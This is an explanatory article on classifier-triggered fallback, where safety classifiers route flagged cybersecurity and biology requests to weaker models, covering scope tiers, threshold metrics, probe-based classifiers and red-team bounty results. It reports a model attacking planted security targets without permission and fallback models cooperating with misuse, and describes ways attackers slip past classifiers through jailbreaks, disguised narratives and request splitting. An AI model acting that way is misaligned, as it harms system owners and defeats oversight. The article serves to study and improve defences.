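# Classifier-triggered fallback to weaker models: setting, testing and running the safety threshold

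## What classifier-triggered fallback is

Classifier-triggered fallback is a safeguard that some AI companies place around their most capable language models. An automated safety classifier scores each request for likely misuse. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, a less capable model (the fallback model) answers in place of the one the user asked for (the strong model). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, both used this safeguard in 2026, mainly for requests that could help with cyberattacks or, in Anthropic's case, biological weapons.

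Most of the difficulty is in setting the threshold, because a classifier scores text, while the danger depends on what someone intends to do with the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A developer might send this request to patch a program, and an intruder might send it to break into one. Both get the weaker model if the threshold is low and the strong model if it is high.

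### One request, start to finish

Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the general public in June 2026, for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Automated checks run on this request, as they do on every request to the model, according to the developer guide *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). The classifiers review more than the user's typed words, including memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, according to Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. An attached document can therefore trigger a classifier even when the question about it is innocent.

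The classifier is a separate, smaller AI system whose output can be pictured as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the exploit request scores 0.83 and the threshold is 0.5 (both figures are invented). The classifier fires because the score is above the threshold. If the request had scored 0.31, Fable 5 would have answered, and the user would have seen no sign of the check.

Once the classifier fires, Anthropic's apps rerun the request in the same conversation on a model from the less capable Opus family. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. A classifier can also fire partway through a response, which stops the strong model's output before the fallback model starts. The user may still not get an answer, because Opus has its own safety systems, which may also block the exploit request.

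### Why a weaker model may answer

The case for fallback rests on uplift, the help a model gives a malicious user beyond what they could get elsewhere. In the launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said that its top tier of models might provide help with serious harm that a search engine, for instance, could not. If uplift is the concern, the danger of an answer depends on the model giving it as well as on the question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Opus 5, which takes over Fable 5's flagged biology requests, has less biological capability and so "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user".

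The fallback model is usually one that anyone can already select, so an attacker who triggers the classifier doesn't gain access to anything new. The fallback model may still be risky, but the provider accepted that risk when it released the model, and sending flagged requests to it adds little more.

The argument weakens if the two models have similar ability in the area at issue, and gaps in ability do close. Biology questions never trigger fallback in Opus 5, but its successor, Opus 5.5, has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* attributes this to the increase in capability.

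Distillation means using a model's outputs to train a competing model. It fits the uplift argument loosely, because the concern is that someone will copy the strong model's overall ability, more than any single answer. Fable 5 launched with a fallback for suspected distillation, which makes some sense because a weaker model's outputs are less useful for this. Anthropic blocks such requests outright on Opus 5 and 5.5.

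The other argument for fallback is that people with honest purposes get a weaker answer after a false alarm, instead of no answer. A provider can therefore tolerate more false alarms and set the classifier to flag a wider range of requests. Anthropic did this when it launched Fable 5, sending almost all biology requests to the fallback model. It argued that the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months.

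Anthropic also called a reply from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal". That is plausible for a student with a question about cell biology, but less so for a working scientist. In August 2026 Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. For people in those jobs, fallback comes close to not having the strong model.

### Refusals, blocks and other kinds of routing

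A refusal comes from the model itself, which is trained to decline certain requests and tell the user so. In a help page for Daybreak, a programme that gives vetted users wider cybersecurity access, OpenAI distinguishes such refusals from system-level messages that "block, slow, or reroute a request before completion". Fallback is a system-level measure, and the strong model plays no part in the decision.

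A block is also system-level, but no model answers after the classifier fires. The same classifier can trigger either a fallback or a block. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged Fable 5 prompt went to Claude Opus 4.8. In the API, which other software uses to call the model, the same flag produced no answer unless the developer had turned fallback on, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so people benchmarking the model had to search the logs to find out which model they had been grading. OpenAI's response also varies by product. Codex can send a flagged request to a weaker model, whereas suspicious traffic in the API leads to an error message or a temporary loss of access, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

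Some designs fall in between. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes an extra automated check that pauses a flagged request, then either lets the response continue or withholds it. The user may be offered a retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. The user then decides whether to downgrade, and OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models silently.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes another option, in which the same model can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) from users flagged as potentially high risk. The model remains just as capable, so the protection depends on it continuing to refuse under pressure. A weaker model can give less help with harmful tasks even if a user persuades it to comply.

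Fallback also resembles cost routing, in which a router estimates how hard each request is and sends the easy ones to a cheaper model. A cost router's mistakes matter little, because they only waste some computing or produce a mediocre answer. But a safety classifier that misses a dangerous request may let through help with a weapon, and some users will work hard to make it miss.

OpenAI routes sensitive ChatGPT conversations in the opposite direction. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), it said it would soon send some conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked. A reasoning model spends longer working through a problem before it answers. OpenAI chose these models because, it said, they follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts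 better.

Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch was temporary and happened message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Here too an automated system changes the model for safety, but OpenAI chose a model that it expected to give a vulnerable person a better answer and was not trying to withhold capability.

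### Four outcomes and three rates

A request is either harmful or benign, and the classifier either fires or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. An imaginary service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier fires on 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the benign ones.

| | Classifier fires, fallback model answers | Classifier does not fire, strong model answers |
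|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Caught: 95 | Missed: 5 |
| Benign request | False alarm: 9,999 | Correctly passed: 989,901 |

Three rates describe the result:

- Recall is the share of harmful requests on which the classifier fires: 95 / 100 = 95%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of benign requests on which it fires: 9,999 / 999,900 = 1%.
- Precision is the share of firings that are correct: 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%.

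So fewer than one switch in a hundred is correct, although the classifier looks good on the first two measures. Benign requests outnumber harmful ones by about ten thousand to one, so wrongly switching 1% of them produces about a hundred mistaken switches for every harmful request.

Anthropic published a different measure at Fable 5's launch, the fallback rate, which is the share of all traffic that goes to the fallback model, rightly or wrongly. In the example, it is 10,094 requests in a million, or about 1%. Anthropic's figure was under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News pointed out that this includes justified switches, so it gives an upper limit on the disruption but doesn't measure false alarms separately.

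It also counts sessions, and a session can hold many requests, so a per-session rate is not interchangeable with a per-request rate. If each request had an independent 1% chance of triggering the classifier, a session of five requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one switch. Real flags surely cluster in certain sessions, so this conversion is only approximate.

The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as harmful. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its scope, and the biology classifier's scope includes dual-use research. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. If a vaccine researcher's request falls within the scope, Anthropic counts a flag on it as correct, even though the researcher intends no harm. The running example counts such a flag as a false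 positive, so the vaccine researcher belongs among the 9,999. A provider that counts by scope can truthfully report a false-positive rate well below the share of honest requests that it switches to a weaker model.

### How the practice developed

Developers used classifiers to block answers before they used them to reroute requests. By the time of Fable 5, Anthropic had long used them to stop its models from answering a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) listed blocking output and routing prompts to "safer or less capable models" among the responses to activity that appears unsafe. Rerouting reached Codex in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its scheme for rating dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's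 *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the rating as a precaution taken without definitive evidence. Flagged requests went to GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI documentation cited in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). Fable 5 followed on 9 June, with Opus 4.8 as its fallback model. Anthropic suspended access within weeks and had restored it with new guardrails by 2 July (Harvey, 2026, *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It*). By 7 August, Opus 5 was answering Fable 5's flagged biology requests. Opus 5 has its own fallback for offensive cybersecurity requests, and Anthropic extended fallback to Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

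It is less certain how the newest models treat a flagged request. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes the two as one underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that apply for access. Anthropic split the June models in much the same way, so fallback has probably carried over, though the help article with the switching rules names only Fable 5 and 5.1.

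*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI adjusted where its GPT-6.2 models themselves draw the line on refusing high-risk requests. The models were released the same month, and OpenAI made the change after it saw them become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get harmful output past the safeguards. OpenAI's Daybreak help page, which covers GPT-6 models, still warns users that they may see a message saying a request went to a fallback model, so rerouting has not disappeared from that generation. Whether a flagged GPT-6.2 request leads to a model switch, a delay or an error may well depend on the product, as it did with OpenAI's earlier models.

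## Choosing what triggers the switch and which model takes over

Before training a classifier or setting a threshold, a provider has to write down which requests should trigger the switch. People or models then use this scope to label example requests, and testers use it to count misses and false alarms, so a more accurate classifier can't correct a mistake in the scope.

### The cybersecurity scope

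Anthropic published a post on its cybersecurity scope after it restored access to Fable 5. The post sorts requests into four tiers, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless.

| Tier | Two examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Flag all |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit; penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses) | Flag, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
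| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but flag a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing security patches | Allow; any flag is probably a false alarm |

Anthropic writes of "blocking" these requests, but on most interfaces a flagged request goes to the fallback model.

Some techniques in the prohibited tier have honest uses, such as getting past antivirus software, which defenders regularly practise. Anthropic prohibits them anyway because they can do great harm and often turn up in real attacks. In the high-risk tier, whether a request is honest or criminal depends on who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, and a classifier usually can't check either. For now, Anthropic flags both honest and criminal requests, so a professional penetration tester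 can't really use Fable 5 for the job.

It was harder to decide when vulnerability finding, the search for security flaws in software, should trigger the switch. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models could also find, but not the very complex ones that usually take a top expert. This rule follows from the uplift argument, but it is difficult for a classifier to apply. Nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it, and the request looks the same whether the flaw is easy or hard to find. The set of flaws the rule allows also changes whenever another company releases a better model.

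For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a line that is easier to apply, because it depends on the kind of file the user supplies, which a classifier can detect. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, anyone may use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but the classifiers still flag searches in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software ships. Anthropic reasons that searching binaries is more often an attacker's technique, since attackers may not have the source code. It accepts that the classifiers will also flag people who search binaries for innocent reasons.

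Test results in the same document suggest that allowing source-code searches gave users little they couldn't already get from Opus 5, which was open to everyone and already allowed these searches. Anthropic had its models look for flaws in open-source projects and then start building exploits from them. Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, made at least some progress in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5 did so in 79.4%. The models differed much more at building exploits, where Mythos 5.1 earned the top score on 17 targets and Opus 5 on 4. Fable 5.1's classifiers still cover exploit development.

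OpenAI categorised uses differently for GPT-5.3-Codex, as low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use or harmful actions. It counted large-scale scanning as high-risk, whereas Anthropic puts scanning of public systems in its low-risk tier. Anthropic lists taking malware apart to learn how it works as benign, but OpenAI names it among the uses that its vetted-access programme supports. OpenAI acknowledges that experts may disagree about borderline cases even when they use the same categories.

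The two companies also handle the high-risk category differently. OpenAI let any logged-in user make such requests by default, subject to monitoring, and required proof of identity from people who made them often. Anthropic's classifiers are supposed to fire on the first such request.

### Switching a whole subject

Fable 5's biology scope at launch was much cruder. Almost all biology requests, even basic ones, went to Opus 4.8, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 dodges basic biology*. A scope this wide only needs a classifier that can recognise biology, which is far easier than telling dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. It is also harder to evade, because rewording a question about a pathogen to sound like homework doesn't help if the classifier flags biology homework too.

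The biology fallbacks disadvantaged students, patients and working biologists. Anthropic narrowed the scope of the trigger in August 2026, which cut biology fallbacks by roughly 85%, according to IntuitionLabs. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design, still trigger a switch.

Switching every request on the subject to a weaker model would have been far more disruptive in cybersecurity, because ordinary programming is full of logins, passwords and network code. Even OpenAI's narrower scope for Codex caused false alarms, and Vaughan lists authentication code, cookie handling and network protocol parsing among the common causes.

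Another trigger for Fable 5 at launch was a request to help develop frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, says that Anthropic first planned to handle a narrow set of these requests by altering queries and steering the model without telling the user. Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours, after strong objections. The revised system card's change log confirms that Anthropic replaced it with a fallback to an Opus model.

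The commentary calls Anthropic's motives legitimate even if they are partly competitive. That seems fair, but it means a safety classifier can cover requests that threaten the provider's commercial position as well as ones that threaten the public. Users have reason to want the classifier's scope in writing, if only to see which kind of threat a trigger is meant to address.

### The fallback model for each domain

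After Fable 5 launched, Anthropic began choosing the fallback model by domain. The entries below for Opus 5 and 5.5 come from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, and those for Fable 5.1 follow the setup Anthropic tested for its system card.

| Model the user chose | Cybersecurity | Biology | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
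| Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |

Anthropic doesn't state a general rule, but the last three rows are all consistent with sending a flagged request to the most capable Opus model that has no switch of its own in that domain. If Fable 5.1 sent an exploit request to Opus 5, Opus 5's classifier would probably pass it on to Opus 4.8 anyway.

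The pattern reflects what Opus 5 can do in each domain. In a test on the Firefox browser, Opus 5 built a working exploit in 131 of 250 trials. This is far fewer than the 245 for Mythos 5.1, but still too many to make Opus 5 a safe fallback for attackers' requests. In biology, Anthropic judges that Opus 5 improves on Opus 4.8 but falls short of Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to significant risk. A biologist whose request triggers the switch therefore gets a better answer from Opus 5 than Opus 4.8 would give, and Anthropic thinks the added danger is small.

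The distillation requests that Opus 5 and 5.5 block outright are attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, for example by asking for it word for word. (Users can still ask "why did you do that?") Anthropic doesn't explain why it blocks these requests instead of switching models, but a fallback model couldn't reproduce another model's reasoning, and giving out its own would probably leak something else that Anthropic wants to protect.

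### What makes a fallback model acceptable

A provider that doesn't want the strong model to answer can always block the request, so a fallback model has to do better than a block. Let p be the probability that a flagged request is harmful. Let h be the harm that the fallback model's answer adds if the request is harmful, and b the benefit of its answer if the request is benign. Fallback beats a block when

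(1 − p) × b > p × h

The imaginary classifier described earlier fired on 95 harmful requests and 9,999 benign ones, so fallback is better unless h is more than about 105 times b. That might be reassuring for minor mischief, but for biological weapons the harm from a single useful answer could be millions of times the benefit of an ordinary one. For the gravest harms, then, the benefit to a large number of benign users can't make up for a fallback model that gives real help to attackers, so the model has to offer very little uplift in the domain concerned.

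If anyone can already select the fallback model and it keeps its own safeguards, h is close to zero. If the switch skipped Opus 4.8's usual checks, flagged users would get a version of the model that nobody can select, and we could no longer infer much about the risk from Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4.8.

The fallback model also has to be good enough to make b worth having. If it refuses or answers badly, the benign user is hardly better off than if the request had been blocked. Vaughan describes this problem with GPT-5.2, which took over flagged Codex requests. It was noticeably worse at coding and stricter about anything close to security, so legitimate security work could be refused after the switch.

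Anthropic has some evidence that Opus 4.8 meets the uplift requirement. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests, so it performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 provides no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8, and it doesn't report separate cyber results. The conclusion is sound for requests the classifiers catch, but capability tests are openly about hacking. An attacker who disguises a request well enough to get past the classifiers still reaches Fable 5.1.

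GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI offered for retrying requests delayed by an extra check, is a more doubtful case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Luna as High in cybersecurity and biology, the same rating as the larger models in the family. Luna is less capable overall, and OpenAI tailors its safeguards to each model, but the rating makes it hard to argue that Luna provides little uplift. The retry option didn't last long, and by the end of July 2026 OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* described only a check followed by an answer or, in some cases, no answer.

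### Switching a request, a conversation or an account

When the classifier fires, the provider can switch one request, the rest of the conversation, or everything the account sends. If it switches only one request, a false alarm affects only one answer. But this is weak against an attacker who splits a project into steps that each look harmless. OpenAI calls this mosaic decomposition and lists it as an under-studied risk. After studying past and possible attacks, it also concluded that serious cyber risk is best judged by whole operations or campaigns rather than single actions.

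Anthropic's apps switch the conversation to the fallback model. A user who switches back may trigger the classifier again because it still reads the original request, so Anthropic suggests editing that message before retrying. Reading the whole conversation helps the classifier detect a harmful plan spread over several messages, but an attacker can start a new conversation. Anthropic is also adding account trust signals to its safeguards, so its decisions may not depend on the conversation alone.

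OpenAI's design for GPT-5.3-Codex assessed both individual requests and accounts. A fast classifier picked out content about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then sorted it into OpenAI's risk categories. OpenAI used the results to send "some high-risk traffic" to less capable models and to track each account's risk over time. Vaughan adds that repeated flags could send every request from an account to GPT-5.2 until the user gained trusted access or the restriction expired.

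Counting flags by account makes it harder to hide a campaign by splitting it into small steps, but false alarms can cost heavy users their access. Suppose an account loses the strong model after three flags in a month, and each benign request has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm (again, these figures are invented). Someone who sends 20 benign requests a month has about a 0.1% chance of losing access, while someone who sends 500 equally benign requests has an 88% chance. A provider can reduce the problem by counting flags as a share of requests, or by having a person review the case before the restriction takes effect. OpenAI says it uses human review for certain high-risk cases and that its enforcement thresholds vary by product. It calls account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained".

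An account may also represent many people. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's API can attach a separate identifier to each of its users. If it doesn't, suspicious activity in its traffic may lead OpenAI to suspend the whole company's access.

OpenAI has kept only part of its February design. An early help page for GPT-5.6 described extra checks that could temporarily cover every request from an account to the larger models, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. The end-of-July version no longer mentioned these checks. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI applies the stricter refusals described earlier to accounts that seem risky. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its monitoring systems also use more context for these users.

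One likely reason for the change is that OpenAI now trusts the strong model more. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. OpenAI's Daybreak help page shows that switching is still possible, but it is probably no longer the main response.

### When the fallback model behaves worse

A fallback model is usually older as well as weaker, and developers try to improve their models' behaviour with each release. The switch could therefore move a sensitive conversation to a model that is more likely to help with misuse or mislead the user.

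Anthropic tested this for Fable 5.1 with its automated behavioural audit, in which AI investigators put a model through many scenarios and its behaviour is scored out of ten for various kinds of misconduct. Anthropic ran about 720 investigations per model with its classifiers on. Fable 5.1's flagged cyber requests went to Opus 4.8, and its flagged biology and AI research requests went to Opus 5. For comparison, Mythos 5.1 ran without cyber classifiers, and its remaining classifiers could block a conversation but not switch models.

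Anthropic reports that fallback caused minor regressions on several measures, as it had for Opus 5, but argues that the model taking over is also less capable of giving uplift. It also argues that at scores this low, measures such as cooperation with misuse mostly reflect a willingness to give slight help rather than how dangerous that help is.

The small size of the regressions is only partly reassuring, because the scores average over all the investigations, presumably including many in which no classifier fired. If one investigation in ten led to a switch, and behaviour after the switch was a full point worse, the average would move by only 0.1. The two setups differed in their classifiers as well as in fallback, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the switch.

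The older model can also be the better-behaved one. In Anthropic's main audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5, so a biology switch from Fable 5.1 goes to a model with a slightly better record. The regressions in behaviour probably come mostly from cyber requests. At the June launch, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 showed similar levels of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or cooperation with misuse, and Mythos 5.1 has since improved on Mythos 5.

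Anthropic's reply is convincing for misuse, where an attacker needs expertise that the fallback model lacks. It is weaker for harm that takes little skill, such as deleting a user's files or reporting an unfinished task as done. A less capable model may even be more likely to make some of these mistakes.

The gap between an older model and a newer one can also be much larger than in Anthropic's audit. OpenAI gave its models very hard exploit-writing tasks and planted targets in the surrounding security infrastructure to see whether a model would attack those instead. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the planted targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Sending Astra's flagged cyber requests to Sol would therefore move hacking tasks to the model more likely to attack systems without permission. Making Astra refuse more avoids that particular problem because the better-behaved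 model still handles the task.

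## Building the classifier and checking its scores

Once the scope is written, a provider needs a classifier that can apply it to every request without slowing the answer or costing too much to run. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes a cybersecurity classifier with two stages. The first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the strong model's activations (the internal numbers the model computes while processing text). The probe screens all traffic and escalates whatever looks related to cybersecurity. The second stage is a separate language model, trained as a classifier, that reads only the escalated traffic. Its score and the probe's together determine whether the safeguard fires. Anthropic uses the same design for Opus 5.

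### Why two stages

The probe adds very little computation because the strong model has already computed the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for an open model with 27 billion parameters, a linear probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word). Running a small separate language model takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

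Let c₁ be the cost of running the first stage on a request, c₂ the cost of running the second, and e the share of requests that the first stage escalates. The average cost per request is

c₁ + e × c₂

Cunningham and colleagues tested an early version whose first stage was itself a language model. It used about a third as much compute as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 1, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Replacing the first stage with a probe makes c₁ almost zero. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the average compute fell to about 0.055, an eighth of what it had been.

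The saving has a price in recall. A harmful request that the first stage passes never reaches the second, so

overall recall = first-stage recall × second-stage recall on escalated requests

If the probe escalates 90% of harmful requests and the second stage catches 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%. A perfect second stage would raise that only to 90%. The usual remedy is to set a low threshold for the first stage, since a needless escalation uses a little extra compute but doesn't worsen the answer. Anthropic's cyber probe also has a fairly easy task because, like OpenAI's fast classifier for Codex, it only has to recognise the subject.

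Combining the two scores helps if the stages tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores matched a language-model classifier's less closely than two such classifiers' scores matched each other. Averaging the probe's and classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either alone. They chose the best weights for the average on the same data they used to measure success, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

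### Training data from a written constitution

A provider can't collect enough real requests for help with chemical weapons to train a classifier, so it has to make them up. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifier should flag and what it should allow. Under its chemical weapons constitution, the classifier should flag help with purifying restricted chemicals and allow explanations of high-school chemistry.

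A language model without safety training writes requests that cover every category on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model filters out any refusals. The researchers then translate and paraphrase the examples and wrap them in known jailbreaks, so the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. They also add ordinary harmless requests and attacks written by automated red-teaming systems, which look for ways past the safeguards.

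The list of allowed content matters as much as the list of forbidden content. A classifier trained on many examples of dangerous chemistry but few of harmless chemistry may learn to flag all chemistry. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology trigger, it first rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It then made new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier. Much of the fall in biology fallbacks therefore came from a better description of what to allow.

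For the cyber classifiers, Anthropic started from a set of harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks from several rounds of automated red teaming. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps, because these make widespread abuse possible.

If one label covers a whole conversation, a harmless opening counts as harmful whenever the user asks for something dangerous an hour later. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the AI developer Reflection AI avoid this by dividing each conversation into chunks and labelling them separately. A language model answers a fixed series of policy questions about each chunk, and the chunk gets no label if the answers don't settle how to label it. Labelling by chunk allows the score to fall again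 after the strong model refuses or the work turns harmless. But the unlabelled chunks are presumably the hardest ones, so leaving them out makes the test easier as well as the training data cleaner.

### What the Constitutional Classifiers tests found

Anthropic's first system showed that classifiers could stop determined attackers, but it blocked too much ordinary traffic to be used in a product. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of harmful questions. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody had submitted an attack that got the model to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The prototype also blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

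An improved version, trained on the chemical weapons constitution, stopped 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. People usually quote these figures, but the human attackers spent their 3,000 hours on the prototype, not this version. With the prototype's broader constitution, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

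Cunningham and colleagues compared four later designs, again on questions about weapons of mass destruction. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| Design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
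| One classifier reading input and output together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and easy to believe, but the evidence on false alarms is more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. In their own table, however, the earlier type of system blocks only 0.073%, and the final design blocks slightly more than the two designs before it.

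The evidence that the final design is harder to break is weak, because successful attacks were rare. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the first design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. No attack on the final design got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the design in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools.

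### Probes on long and disguised requests

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect cyber misuse of its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that a probe can do well on short prompts and fail almost completely on long ones. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to act as a classifier.

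| Test requests | Error measured | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarms | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Benign security requests that resemble attacks | False alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long inputs | Misses | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks disguised in a narrative | Misses | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

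The linear probe averages its score over the whole input, so one harmful sentence among several code repositories barely changes the result. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. This fixes the problem without training on long inputs, which would have cost about 22 times as much. However, taking the highest score can cause false positives, because a stray high value is more likely in a long input. One variant flagged 82% of long, harmless inputs.

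The result for disguised attacks is more worrying for a two-stage design because, at that threshold, the selected probe would cap the system's recall on them at 57.5%, however good the second stage was. A lower threshold would raise the cap but escalate more traffic.

Kramár and colleagues also tried a cascade in which the probe classifies requests with clearly high or low scores, and the language model classifies only those in between. It made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Unlike Anthropic's design, this cascade doesn't send a benign request to the language model for a second check if the probe gives it a clearly high score by mistake.

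Alfano and colleagues report a stronger result for probes. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations, their probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a monitor using the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. Probes are usually found to be less accurate than language-model classifiers, but this one had the advantage of training on more than a million chunks labelled by the same process as the test data. Although the benign conversations were deliberately difficult, flagging 5% of them would still leave many false alarms for a second stage to correct.

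### Ranking, and a perfect recall score

A good classifier gives harmful requests higher scores than benign ones. A ROC curve shows how well it does this by plotting recall against the false-alarm rate at each threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

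Each threshold gives one point on the curve, which combines recall and a false-alarm rate. A recall figure is incomplete without the false-alarm rate, because any classifier can reach 100% recall if the threshold is low enough. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored text for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model). At a threshold of 0.0527, it missed no attacks in the calibration data but flagged 98.6% of the benign examples.

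For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic collected examples from the prohibited and high-risk dual-use tiers of its cyber scope and charted how many the classifiers flagged. It reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate this evaluation", so their recall was at or very near 100%. That is good evidence that they don't miss a whole category in the scope, which is a real risk when much of the training data is artificial.

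Fable 5.1's classifiers and an earlier set both scored close to the maximum, so the chart can't show whether the newer ones are better. Anthropic doesn't give the number of examples, and a perfect score on 50 would mean much less than one on 5,000. Each model is scored with its own safeguards, so an older model may do badly because its safeguards cover less. High recall on a fixed set of examples is also weak evidence that the classifiers would stop attackers who keep rewording a request until it passes. False alarms need separate tests. In one, on defensive coding, Fable 5.1 blocked much less than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5.

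### Calibration

Ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave the ROC curve unchanged, even though a request that scored 0.8 would now score 0.4. Scores are calibrated if they can be read as probabilities. A provider needs calibrated scores to calculate the threshold from how bad each kind of mistake is. It can use uncalibrated scores if it instead picks a threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate on sample traffic, as Cunningham and colleagues did with a public collection of chat logs.

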